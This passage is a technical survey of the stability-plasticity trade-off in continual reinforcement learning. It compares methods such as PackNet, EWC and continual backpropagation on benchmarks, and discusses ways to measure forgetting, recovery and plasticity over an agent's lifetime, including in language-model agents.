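Sometimes an agent will never face its old tasks again. A robot whose gripper wears down, for example, no longer needs the exact movements that worked when the gripper was new. Pan and colleagues call a related scenario *lifelong adaptation*, in which the agent trains on a sequence of tasks but the experimenter tests it only on new ones. Forgetting is then not a problem in itself, and the scores that matter are end-of-task performance and forward transfer.

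This substantially changes the Continual World ranking. Fine-tuning, which has the lowest final average in the table, nearly matches PackNet without any protection against forgetting. EWC drops from second place to fourth, behind fine-tuning and A-GEM. A forgetting score is still worth reporting as a diagnostic, because losing a skill can slow the learning of later tasks that build on it, as in the three-task sequences described earlier.

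If old tasks return and the agent can train on them again, the harm from forgetting is the reward the agent loses while it relearns. Nisioti and colleagues report the cumulative return during training, which includes this loss. Suppose agent Y's score on task 1 has fallen to 0.2 and climbs steadily back to 0.9 over 100,000 steps of retraining, while agent X's score stays at 0.6. If the task returns for a million steps, agent Y averages about 0.87 and is clearly better. If it returns for only 50,000 steps, agent Y averages about 0.38 and agent X is better. The two agents do equally well when each visit lasts about 117,000 steps.

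## What measured results say about the tension

In some problems, an agent provably can gain stability only by losing plasticity, and vice versa. Many papers treat this trade-off as general, but published comparisons are mixed, and a few methods have improved both at once.

### One estimate can't serve two tasks

The clearest case for a real trade-off involves no neural network. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that keeps its value estimates in a table, with one number per state. If a state is worth 10 in task A and 0 in task B, any estimate *u* between 0 and 10 has an error of 10 − *u* on task A and *u* on task B, so the two errors always add up to 10. An agent whose learning rate shrinks over time settles near the average, 5, and is wrong on both tasks. An agent with a constant learning rate keeps adjusting to the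 current task and overwrites its estimate for the other. Adding more states to the table wouldn't help, because the agent is in the same state in both tasks. A separate table for each task would help, but the agent would have to know which task it was facing.

Their remedy is to add two estimates. A permanent estimate moves slowly and settles at the average over all tasks. A transient estimate quickly learns the correction for the current task, then resets to zero when the task changes. In the example, the permanent estimate settles at 5 and the transient one learns +5 on task A and −5 on task B. The sum is then exact on the current task, and the error just after a switch is 5 instead of 10.

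The permanent estimate also retains more than an ordinary learner does. If an ordinary learner has fully adapted to a randomly drawn later task, then for a single state

expected squared error on the old task = (old value − average value)² + variance of the values across tasks.

With values of 10 and 0 equally likely, this is 25 + 25 = 50, while the permanent estimate's squared error is the first 25. Anand and Precup prove the corresponding result for whole tables, assuming tasks come at random from a fixed set. They also prove a tighter upper bound on the error early in a new task, but this doesn't guarantee a lower error at every step.

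Using two estimates reduces the trade-off but does not remove it. While the agent works on task B, its permanent estimate for task A is still off by 5, and the agent has to relearn that difference when A returns.

PT-DQN applies the same idea to neural networks. One version updates the permanent network at fixed intervals and lets the transient network decay gradually, so it needs no signal that the task has changed. Meinert and colleagues count the method as partial evidence for lasting stability and plasticity, since the tests used only finite runs with scheduled changes.

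The two estimates may also need different inputs. In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Anand and Precup tested this in a seven-state corridor with a reward at each end, changing the size of the rewards every 50 episodes. In one agent, the transient estimate used a single feature related to the reward's location, and the permanent estimate used the other three. This agent adjusted within five episodes of each change. An agent that used all four features for both estimates learned nothing useful in the first 50 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning with its weights reset at every change did worst, so discarding what it had learned didn't produce the fastest learning. The researchers picked the transient feature by hand, so this test can't show that an agent would find a good split itself. For larger problems, including the survival game Craftax-Classic,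 they replaced the hand-picked feature with a memory that works directly on raw observations, and it beat strong baselines.

### Eight methods in the same kitchens

MEAL has one of the broadest comparisons of methods in deep reinforcement learning. These are Tomilin and colleagues' results on the easy kitchens. ER-ACE replays stored experience and uses different losses for old and new data. Online MAS is a version of MAS in which importances fade over time, as in Online EWC.

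| Method | Average score | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.32 |
| A-GEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| ER-ACE | 1.10 | 0.19 | −0.24 |
| MAS | 1.28 | 0.03 | −0.49 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Online MAS | 1.63 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

EWC forgot almost nothing but learned new kitchens much more slowly than an agent trained from scratch. A-GEM was the only method with positive forward transfer, but it forgot a lot. Tomilin and colleagues say a plot of these results shows a clear trade-off.

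Comparing two versions of the same method gives better evidence for a trade-off. On the medium kitchens, MAS had forgetting of 0.01 and forward transfer of −0.55. Letting the importances fade raised forward transfer to −0.08 but also raised forgetting to 0.22. On the hard kitchens, the same change raised forward transfer from −0.67 to −0.16 and forgetting from 0.00 to 0.29.

The rest of the table doesn't fit a single line. Five of the seven other methods had better forward transfer than fine-tuning, which should be the most plastic because it does nothing to protect old weights. Online EWC beat it on both measures. Methods that forgot more did not reliably transfer better, as they would if forgetting always increased plasticity. The correlation between the two scores across the eight methods is only 0.16 on the easy kitchens, 0.26 on the medium ones and 0.29 on the hard ones, and with so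 few methods none of these is distinguishable from zero.

MEAL's forward transfer formula can give unreliable values when scores exceed 1. The average score is a simpler check for the five methods with forgetting of 0.03 or less, because it is close to their end-of-task score. Both measures rank these methods, from lowest to highest, as EWC, MAS, Online EWC, Online MAS and PackNet.

In the earlier comparison, ordinary EWC learned less than Online EWC without remembering more. Its position in the table therefore reflects the method more than any limit on what an agent can do.

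A trade-off does appear among the best methods on the hard kitchens. PackNet had no forgetting and forward transfer of −0.33, Online MAS had forgetting of 0.29 and forward transfer of −0.16, and A-GEM had 0.41 and −0.08. None of these three dominates another, but at least one of them dominates each of the remaining five. Most methods therefore had room to improve on both measures before reaching any limit visible in these results.

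### How PackNet avoids the choice, and what it needs

PackNet divides the weights of one network among the tasks. After training on a task, it keeps a fixed share of the weights, usually the largest, and sets the rest to zero. It briefly retrains the kept weights to recover lost performance, then freezes them. It trains the zeroed weights on the next task, which can also use the frozen weights without changing them. When an old task returns, PackNet switches off every weight added since, so later training can't affect behavior on that task.

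When PackNet runs on CW20, the first task trains the whole network, the tenth can train 55% of it, and the twentieth can train only the remaining 5%. PackNet can therefore learn only while some weights are still free.

PackNet also needs a signal when each task ends, so that it can freeze the right weights, and the task's identity at test time, so that it can select the right ones. Meinert and colleagues point out that freezing also prevents later revision. If a route through a kitchen becomes blocked, the agent can't correct the frozen skill and has to learn the changed kitchen as a new task. PackNet also doesn't detect repeated tasks. On the second pass through CW20, it set aside the other half of the network for ten tasks the agent could already do, which Wołczyk and colleagues call a potentially inefficient use of capacity.

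Because of these requirements, PackNet's results show only that stability and plasticity can coexist in one network over a known number of announced tasks, not that an agent can manage both when it has to work out for itself what has changed.

### When remembering helps new learning

In the three-task experiments described earlier, fine-tuning transferred better to the last task than PackNet or EWC, although it forgot more. Forgetting should slow learning if old skills are useful for new tasks, but it can't explain PackNet's poor result, because PackNet had frozen its weights for the first task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that building on the weights chosen for the second task may have been enough to hurt learning on the third.

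A later study by Wołczyk and colleagues found that behavioral cloning, another form of protection, does help. At the end of each task, the agent saves a small sample of observations along with its policy's outputs for them. While it trains on later tasks, an extra loss penalizes the policy for departing from the saved outputs. The weights can change as long as the old behavior stays the same. ClonEx-SAC also improves exploration. At the start of each task, the agent tries all its old policies and uses the one with the highest return to collect the first 10,000 steps of data.

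| Method (CW20) | Final average | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Cloning protected old skills and produced nearly twice as much transfer as fine-tuning, so protection does not have to slow learning. With only two tasks, cloning the policy neither helped nor hurt transfer, which makes sense because a fine-tuned agent still has its knowledge of the first task when it starts the second. In a longer sequence, the fine-tuned agent has lost most of its earlier skills, while the cloned one can choose among them. Wołczyk and colleagues also suggest that the cloning loss may lead the network to learn more general features.

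Exploration made a large difference for EWC. With random actions at the start of each task, EWC had a final average of 0.60 on CW20 and forward transfer of −0.14. Exploring with the best old policy instead raised these to 0.71 and 0.28, with the same protection method. Someone who saw only the first result would probably have blamed the penalty for the slow learning. PackNet's transfer barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.23.

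The study also shows that it matters which network a method protects. SAC has a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, a value network that evaluates them during training. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks and carried over one part of the agent at a time from the first task to the second.

| What the agent carried over | Average forward transfer |
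|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.06 |
| Old policy for exploration only | 0.09 |
| Critic only | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.35 |
| Critic with all but its last layer frozen | −1.29 |

Freezing most of the critic hurt transfer on every pair. The policy acts alone at test time, so a critic that has forgotten an old task does not directly lower the agent's score on it. Protecting the critic can therefore impair learning without improving retention. When Wołczyk and colleagues varied the strength of critic protection for EWC, L2 and cloning, weak protection made no difference and strong protection lowered the final average. MEAL found the opposite for EWC, so advice against protecting the critic may not hold for other learning algorithms.

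ClonEx-SAC came close to the reference transfer described earlier, which is 0.55 on CW20 after Wołczyk and colleagues adjust it for better exploration. Like PackNet, it uses separate output heads and needs to know when tasks change. It also stores data from every earlier task, which privacy rules may forbid. All the evidence comes from one learning algorithm and one family of robot tasks.

### What restoring plasticity does to memory

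Methods that keep a network trainable usually replace part of it. Dohare and colleagues showed that continual backpropagation preserves plasticity, but they didn't measure how it affects old skills. Jučas (2025) measured this in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, using images of handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task.

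The network trained on 2,500 tasks, seeing each of 10,000 images once per task. The first task came back every 100 tasks. Jučas compared continual backpropagation with four other methods: plain gradient steps, gradient steps with a penalty on large weights, Adam, and shrink-and-perturb, which slightly shrinks all the weights and adds noise. Jučas measured plasticity as the average end-of-task accuracy over the last 50 tasks. One measure of memory was the accuracy on the first 40 tasks after training on each once. Another was the number of new tasks the network could learn before its accuracy on the first task fell below 30%.

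Continual backpropagation learned new tasks well but forgot the most on both memory measures. Returning to the first task 25 times did not help it retain that task any longer. Plain gradient steps and Adam were much less plastic, but they remembered more and benefited from the repeated visits.

The resets are more extensive than their low rate suggests. The usual setting replaces 0.001% of the units at each step, which in a layer of 400 units is one unit every 250 images, or about 40 per task. Between two visits to the first task, the algorithm makes about 4,000 replacements in such a layer, though it may replace some units many times and others never.

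The way the algorithm chooses units can also erase useful ones. A unit's usefulness is a running average:

new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × (size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights).

If a unit had a usefulness of 1 on an old task but contributes only 0.02 on the current one, its usefulness falls to about 0.03 after 500 images. The algorithm may then reset it, although performance on the old task still depends on it. The first section's suggestion that reviving a dormant unit is harmless to old skills holds only if the unit is also dormant on the old tasks' data, and an algorithm that uses only current data can't check this.

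Replacing fewer units reduced forgetting, and resetting only half of a chosen unit's weights preserved plasticity while slightly improving memory of tasks seen once. A lower decay rate (the 0.99 in the formula) also made the network much better at retaining the returning task. Jučas attributes this to a lower rate giving more weight to past usefulness, but the formula implies the reverse. The result still shows that it matters which units are replaced, because the decay rate affects only that choice.

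This is a small study of image classification, and its scrambled images have almost nothing in common from one task to the next. An agent with related tasks, or with a replay buffer that still holds old experience, might forget much less. Still, the result shows that we can't assume a remedy for lost plasticity is harmless to memory without testing it.

Full resets can be harmless when the agent can relearn from stored data. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a milder alternative that keeps the new weights as close as possible to the old ones while evening out how strongly each layer responds to different patterns. Suppose a layer doubles one pattern in its input and shrinks another to a tenth. FIRE sets both strengths to 1 and leaves the patterns unchanged, so the reset network can respond to both but still resembles the old one. Han and colleagues prove that, under certain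 assumptions, this also limits the number of dormant units and the curvature of the loss.

The FIRE paper tests its method on three Atari games and three tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, resetting the network once, halfway through training. Every method started from the same saved agent and replay buffer, so luck before the reset couldn't affect the comparison. FIRE matched or beat a full reset, shrink-and-perturb and plasticity injection.

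These experiments don't measure forgetting of earlier tasks, because each agent trained on only one task. Han and colleagues instead define stability as closeness to the old weights, and assume that the agent can still use its past data. Their mathematical link between weights and features is an upper bound that grows quickly with the size of the weights. Jučas found that changes in the units' outputs tracked forgetting closely, but found no consistent relationship between forgetting and how far the weights had moved. FIRE scores best on the two quantities it was built to optimise, which is weak evidence that it balances stability and plasticity. Testing that would require applying FIRE between tasks and then measuring performance on the old ones.

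### Two recent methods that aim for both

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRL-VLA*, work with robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They derive two upper bounds:

change in return on old tasks ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × *M*(old) × *D*(old)

gain in return on new tasks ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × *M*(new) × *D*(new)

Here γ is the discount factor, *D* is how much the policy has changed on the old or new tasks, and *M* is the largest difference between any one action's value and the policy's average. A general penalty on changing the policy shrinks *D* on both old and new tasks, so it protects old skills but limits new ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore try to keep *M* small on the old tasks only. They freeze a copy of the old critic and penalise the network if its value estimates for stored observations drift from the copy's. A second critic learns the new task freely.

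The bounds explain the design but are too loose to predict forgetting. With γ = 0.99, *M*(old) = 1 and *D*(old) = 0.1, the first bound allows the return to change by 1,980, although the return can't exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The method also needs stored data from old tasks, which Zeng and colleagues rule out when they define the problem.

In the first test, the better of two versions had a final success rate of 0.98 and forgetting of 0.03, compared with 0.00 and 0.62 for plain sequential training. The sequence must have had fewer than four tasks, because one method finished with an average success rate of 0.67 after losing an average of 0.50 on the earlier tasks. With four or more tasks, its average success rate right after training on each task would have had to exceed 1, which is impossible.

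The second test mixed more kinds of task.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Learning without forgetting (holds new outputs near old ones) | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| CRL-VLA, better version | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

CRL-VLA kept and even improved its old skills, but its transfer score was worse than that of plain sequential training. That score measures performance before training on a task, so it doesn't show whether CRL-VLA learned new tasks faster. The identity from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how well it learned them. Subtracting the backward transfer, adjusted for the number of tasks, gives an end-of-task average of 0.57 to 0.66 for CRL-VLA and 0.55 to 0.59 for sequential training. For any given number of tasks, CRL-VLA leads by 0.02 to 0.07 on this average, compared with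 0.12 after the whole sequence, so much of its advantage comes from retention. Neither results table has error bars, so the smaller lead may be noise. When Zeng and colleagues made the penalties too strong, the agent also adapted less well, so the trade-off remained.

*Resolving the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Reinforcement Learning via Complementary Continual Critics* (2026) also splits the work between two critics. One uses continual backpropagation to stay plastic, the other uses EWC to stay stable, and an attention mechanism weights their estimates for each observation. Separating them is sensible because resetting units in a single network could erase the weights that EWC protects. The main results are better robustness and adaptability on DeepMind Control, a set of simulated robots, and CARLA, a driving simulator, but neither robustness nor adaptability measures retention. A stable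 critic preserves an old skill only if it influences the policy, so the evaluation needs forgetting scores for the policy itself. It also needs a comparison against two critics of the same kind.

### Capacity, interference or poor optimisation

When a method improves stability but reduces plasticity, or the reverse, the network may be too small, the tasks may conflict, or the training may be poor. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and the experiments above help to tell them apart.

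Limited capacity probably isn't the main problem in current benchmarks. PackNet fitted all of CW20 into one network and scored higher than EWC with the same architecture, so the network had room for better policies than EWC found. In MEAL's 100-task test, ordinary EWC almost stopped learning, while Online EWC kept learning with an identical network. Training on all tasks at once is a less reliable test of capacity, since PackNet beat the jointly trained network on Continual World.

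A finite network can't store an unlimited number of unrelated skills, so it must eventually run out of capacity. PackNet reaches that limit on a fixed schedule. Other methods could delay it by sharing weights between similar tasks, but a benchmark with ten distinct tasks can't measure how long.

Interference is harder to avoid. No single estimate can be right for two conflicting tasks, as the tabular example showed, so the agent needs some way to tell them apart. Continual World and MEAL give the agent the task's identity, so missing information can't explain much of the trade-off in those benchmarks. Tasks can still interfere through shared weights, but most pairs in Continual World helped each other, and the few negative transfers were small.

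Poor optimisation, broadly defined to include bad exploration and poorly targeted protection, explains more of the published results than the word "dilemma" suggests. EWC's transfer on CW20 rose by 0.42 when the first data was collected differently, and its transfer in MEAL rose by 0.37 when the penalties for older tasks decayed. Neither change added capacity or made the tasks more alike.

Some failures also reduce both stability and plasticity. When Tomilin and colleagues increased the team from two cooks to five in the easy kitchens, Online EWC's forgetting rose from 0.03 to 0.27 and its forward transfer fell from −0.21 to −0.48. Larger teams are harder to train because each cook has to adapt while its teammates are changing too. If stability and plasticity simply traded off, one of the two scores should have improved.

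A direct test would trace a method's trade-off curve once with the standard setup, then once each with a wider network, with the task's identity supplied, and with better exploration. If one change moves the whole curve towards less forgetting and better learning, that suggests what causes the trade-off. The test wouldn't separate the causes perfectly, because a wider network is often easier to train as well as having more capacity. Comparing against a fresh agent of the same width would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to continual learning.

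## Measuring an agent with one lifetime and no announced tasks

Most of the experiments described so far divide training into tasks, and the experimenter knows when each one begins. A warehouse robot's conditions change without a schedule, as its motors wear out and people rearrange the shelves. Nobody can pause these changes to test whether the robot could still do last year's job.

### Why task-based scores fail

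To fill in each row of the score matrix, the experimenter waits until one task ends and then tests the agent on all the others. If a floor's friction drifts a little every day, no task ever ends, so there is no end-of-task score to compare with a later one. The experimenter could divide the run into blocks and treat each as a task, but then the forgetting score would depend on how the run was divided. Short neighboring blocks would be almost the same task, while a long block would mix many conditions.

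Testing is also a problem. Meinert and colleagues want agents to learn online in one uninterrupted lifetime, with no task labels and no resets. Resetting the world to an earlier state for a test could refill a resource the agent had used up or free the agent from a place where it was stuck. The agent would then have to make sense of the sudden change.

In a simulator, the experimenter can copy the agent and the world, set the copied world to an old condition, and test the copied agent there. The original agent never experiences the test. With a physical robot, the experimenter can copy the network but not the world.

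### What to measure instead

The simplest score is the average reward per step over the whole lifetime. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the traditional goal is to find the best policy and then stop learning, whereas a continual learner never stops. Lifetime reward includes the reward the agent loses while it adapts, which a test at the end would miss. But rare disasters barely change this average. A fall that costs a robot 5,000 points lowers its average over 10 million steps by only 0.0005. Also reporting the average over the worst 10,000-step stretch would show the fall, which lowers that average by 0.5.

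Recovery time is the number of steps between a change in the world and the moment the agent's reward reaches a chosen level. The reward that a fresh agent eventually reaches under the new conditions is a fairer level than the agent's old reward, because the new conditions may be harder. Smoothing the reward curve adds a delay to the measured recovery time. In one environment, Mesbahi and colleagues report reward averaged over a window of 1,000 steps. If an agent's reward jumped from 0 to 1, an average over the last 1,000 steps would take 900 steps to reach 0.9. Some runs may never recover, so papers should report the share that did.

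When the environment changes gradually, there is no clear point from which to measure recovery. In a simulator, the experimenter can stop the drift at several points, train a separate agent for a long time at each, and measure how far the original agent's reward falls short of theirs.

If old conditions return, the agent's reward in the first few thousand steps measures what it has kept, and its recovery time measures how quickly it regains the rest. Comparing these results with those from an unfamiliar condition of similar difficulty helps separate retention from the benefits of general experience.

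Comparing the agent with two others helps explain the scores. One is a copy of the agent that stops learning when the world changes. Most deployed systems work this way, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi in *Position*, until their performance degrades and someone retrains them. The other is a fresh agent that starts learning when the change happens. Suppose the three agents perform as follows.

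| Agent | Average reward over the 200,000 steps after the change |
|---|---|
| Original, still learning | 0.80 |
| Frozen copy | 0.50 |
| Fresh agent | 0.65 |

Continuing to learn raised the original agent's score by 0.30, and its earlier experience raised it by 0.15. If the fresh agent had scored 0.90 instead, the earlier experience would have lowered the original's score by 0.10, which could mean that the original had lost plasticity. If the frozen copy had scored highest, continuing to learn would have been harmful, as it was when the simulated ant collapsed on a floor that never changed.

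Some agents have a memory that changes even when their weights don't, so a paper should state exactly which parts of the agent were frozen. The fresh agent should start in the world as the original left it, because otherwise it might find resources that the original had already used up.

### When lifetime reward hides forgetting

Suppose a world goes through four conditions, each lasting a million steps. An agent earns nothing until it has learned the current condition, and then earns 1 per step. Agent F learns a condition in 100,000 steps but forgets it as soon as the next one begins. Agent K protects its old skills, so it takes 150,000 steps to learn a new condition but only 10,000 to recognize one that returns.

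| | Average reward, four new conditions | Average reward, same four again | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent K | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

If the experiment stops after the fourth condition, agent F has the higher lifetime reward, which doesn't show that F has forgotten three of the four conditions. F is the better agent if no condition ever returns. But if the four conditions come back, K overtakes it. K gets more reward overall whenever more than about 36% of the periods are returns to an old condition.

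A paper that uses lifetime reward should state how often old conditions return in its experiment and how often they are likely to return in practice. Any claim about memory requires an experiment that brings some old conditions back or tests copies of the agent on them.

### Plasticity as the influence of observations on actions

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity without using tasks or rewards. For an agent λ and a set of environments *E*, the plasticity from the observations at steps *a* to *b* to the actions at steps *c* to *d* is

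plasticity = max over environments *e* in *E* of I(O(a:b) → A(c:d)),

where

I(O(a:b) → A(c:d)) = sum over *i* from max(a,c) to *d* of I( O(a:min(b,i)) ; A(i) | O(1:a−1), A(1:i−1) ).

Here O(a:b) means the observations from step *a* to step *b*, and A(i) is the action at step *i*. Each term in the sum measures, in bits, how much the observations in the window so far reduce uncertainty about one action, given all the agent's earlier actions and its observations before the window. The sum runs over the chosen actions, and the maximum selects the environment in which the observations influence the agent most.

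For example, suppose agents choose between two buttons for 1,000 steps, and each observation arrives just before the action.

| Agent and world | Plasticity over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Always presses the left button | 0 bits |
| Presses whichever button lights up, with a new random light at every step | 1,000 bits |
| The same, but presses the wrong button 10% of the time | 531 bits |
| Sees one random light at the start, which shows the button that pays, and presses that button for the rest of its life | 1 bit |

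The measure needs no task boundaries and can compare any two periods of an agent's life. It can also reveal a problem that reward doesn't, because an agent that has stopped responding to its observations will have low plasticity even though it may keep scoring well until the environment changes.

The second and fourth agents in the table show that the measure doesn't capture learning itself. The second could follow a fixed rule and never learn, but it scores a thousand times as much as the fourth, which learned something useful for the rest of its life. The fourth agent's information counts only once, because after the first press its later actions are predictable from its earlier ones. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) suggests reporting the measure together with a direct sign of learning, such as how much the weights change at each step.

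Another limitation is that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its own past actions determine what it will see. A network could learn to play a deterministic game from scratch and still have zero plasticity by this measure. Taking the maximum over a set of such games doesn't help, since each gives zero. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's internal state instead of its actions.

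They also leave defining stability to later work. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, interpret the stability–plasticity dilemma under this definition as the problem of finding the right amount of plasticity. This view may be useful for designing an agent, but you can't tell from a single number for plasticity whether the agent has forgotten anything.

There seems to be no published estimate of this quantity for a deep reinforcement-learning agent. Lucas and Precup computed it only in small worlds, the largest of which had 35 states, and left neural networks for future work. In their smallest world, with two states and two actions, the policy they optimised for plasticity reached about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. In the largest, the agent chose a room where every action sent it to a random place over one where it could move freely. The random room gave it more unpredictable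 events to react to, so high plasticity in this sense isn't always desirable.

Estimating the measure for a deep agent would be difficult because each term depends on the whole history. Twenty observations with two possible values each allow more than a million histories, and an agent with one lifetime produces only one history. An experimenter would need many simulated lifetimes or strong simplifying assumptions. *Directed Information* (2026) shows that neural networks can estimate similar quantities for communication channels, so the obstacle may be practical.

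### Tuning on the early part of a lifetime

Mesbahi and colleagues object to tuning over an agent's whole lifetime. For example, someone installing an agent in a water treatment plant can try out settings for a while, but can't run the plant for ten years, pick the best learning rate and start again.

Under their *k*-percent limit, if the agent will run for *n* steps, each setting gets *kn*/100 steps. The experimenter then runs new agents with the best setting for all *n* steps.

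In one test, a DQN agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries of its observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. The full run lasted 10 million steps, and tuning with *k* = 1 used 100,000. The tuned agent learned quickly and then got much worse. Choosing the hyperparameters by average reward, by reward near the end of the tuning period or by the worst seed did not prevent this. The same thing happened when the agent balanced a pole on a cart, although that environment never changed.

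This appears to happen because short tuning favors fast learning. In the paddle experiment, tuning on 1% of the run selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. On the pole task, the short tuning period also led to less exploration. As *k* grew towards 100, performance over the whole run improved.

The best method for preserving plasticity under this limit depended on the environment. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, did best on the pole task but badly in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid where some items switch between good and bad. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned on the first 20% of the run in Jelly Bean World, and pulling the weights back towards their starting values worked best there.

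The 2025 version of the paper argues more strongly against full-lifetime tuning. All the algorithms did equally well when researchers could tune them over the whole lifetime, but the recent continual-learning methods beat the standard ones when researchers could tune on only a fraction of it. Full-lifetime tuning can therefore make a useful method look unnecessary.

Tuning on a fraction of the run also takes far less computation. For the paddle task, Mesbahi and colleagues list hyperparameter values that would give 960 combinations, each with ten seeds. Trying them all on 1% of the run takes 960 million steps, compared with 96 billion for the full run.

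The result depends on what happens in the tuning period. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of its lifetime and run for the second. The tuning period covered only walking, and the tuned SAC agent learned almost nothing when it had to run. This difficulty is realistic, so papers should report both the length of the tuning period and the number of changes it included.

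### When the world drifts

In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards studied agents in environments that changed gradually without any signal to the agent. In one environment, an agent walked through four rooms on a slippery floor, and the probability that the floor replaced its chosen action with another rose and fell in a noisy wave. In the other, the bodies of four simulated robots became heavier and lighter over time.

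The researchers compared methods that restore plasticity (resetting the last layer halfway through training, and continual backpropagation) with methods that protect old knowledge (Online EWC and synaptic consolidation). Synaptic consolidation keeps several copies of the weights in a chain. The first copy learns normally, and each later copy follows its neighbors more slowly, so the slower copies pull the first back towards the values it has held over a longer period.

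They also tried protecting successor features instead of ordinary value estimates. Successor features predict how much of each feature the agent will encounter, and separate weights give the reward for each feature. Suppose an agent expects 0.8 of "green box" and 0.1 of "yellow box", and the rewards are +1 and −1. The value is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the rewards switch, the value of the same behavior becomes −0.7, but the predictions about the boxes are still correct.

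In both environments, the protective methods earned more reward than the resets. Synaptic consolidation worked better than EWC overall, and combining it with successor features worked best when the drift was strong. When the robots' weight changed only mildly, consolidating ordinary value estimates worked best. The other methods still did worse when given larger networks.

The researchers conclude that the main problem under gradual change is a lack of stability, not of plasticity. Their evidence is indirect because they measured learning performance and not plasticity itself. A protective method might do well only because it better suits a world that varies around an average. The noisy wave keeps returning to similar values, and another of their tests used a random process that tends to drift back to its mean. Comparing against a frozen copy would show how much of the reward came from continuing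 to adapt.

The comparison may also disadvantage the plasticity methods, because resetting the last layer disrupts the agent's behavior. Plasticity injection, described earlier, avoids this disruption. The results could also be quite different if the drift never revisited old conditions.

For the four rooms, the researchers also report how many steps the agents took to reach a fixed level of reward. The agents alternated between two tasks with opposite rewards and faced each task twice, so the step counts measure recovery on both the first and second exposure. The tasks switched abruptly while the slipperiness changed gradually, so the step counts don't isolate adaptation to gradual change.

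### Testing several abilities in one lifetime

Meinert and colleagues propose ten properties that a continual reinforcement-learning agent should have, and argue that researchers should test for them together in one agent. For stability and plasticity, that means testing retention, revision, relearning and late learning, and measuring performance throughout each transition to catch any stability gap.

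They count a fall in performance as a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. An agent can deliberately discard knowledge of little value to stay within a fixed memory limit without failing in this sense. This makes evaluation harder, because the experimenter has to decide which old abilities still matter.

One lifetime could test all four abilities if the experimenter plans the right events without announcing them.

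| Event | What to measure |
|---|---|
| An old condition returns after a long absence | Reward in the first steps (retention) and recovery time compared with the first visit (relearning) |
| A familiar rule changes permanently | How long the agent keeps acting on the old rule (revision) |
| Unfamiliar conditions of similar difficulty appear at several ages | Recovery time at each age, compared with a fresh agent (new learning) |

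Existing benchmarks cover only parts of this setting. Continual World and COOM announce task changes and reset the world between episodes. Meinert and colleagues cite Anand and Precup's experiment in Jelly Bean World as giving the agent a single uninterrupted life without task labels, but it tests only a narrow set of abilities.

Their own proposed benchmark also builds on Jelly Bean World. It is a small, persistent world in which a few interacting rules make several abilities matter during the same life. It would report a separate measurement for each ability instead of one combined score. They also present a version that people can play.

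A persistent world also makes agents harder to compare. Their actions have lasting effects, so two agents in the same world will soon face different situations. One might use up a resource that another saves, or stay in one area and never encounter a change. Researchers would need to run many lifetimes per method, and should report which events each agent encountered.

### Memory in language-model agents

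Agents built on language models raise similar questions, since they can learn from stored notes or past conversations while their weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) runs each system with and without its memory on the same problems and calls the difference in reward the gain. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose names and formats change halfway through. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the system has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems within each version, when feedback lets it adapt. If memory adds 0.1 on the first question after the change and 0.4 on average afterwards, the system adapts well but carries over little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view had the highest total gain, 25.4% of the possible improvement. The same model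 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information.

This stability score is closer to forward transfer than to retention, because it measures how well old knowledge helps in a changed environment. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests retention more directly. It saves copies of an agent as unannounced changes occur and tests each copy on separate problems from every stage, including earlier ones. GEPA, a method that rewrites part of the agent's instructions, raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on one kind of tool-using task. The agent lost 13 of those points after moving on to tasks that required a different procedure.
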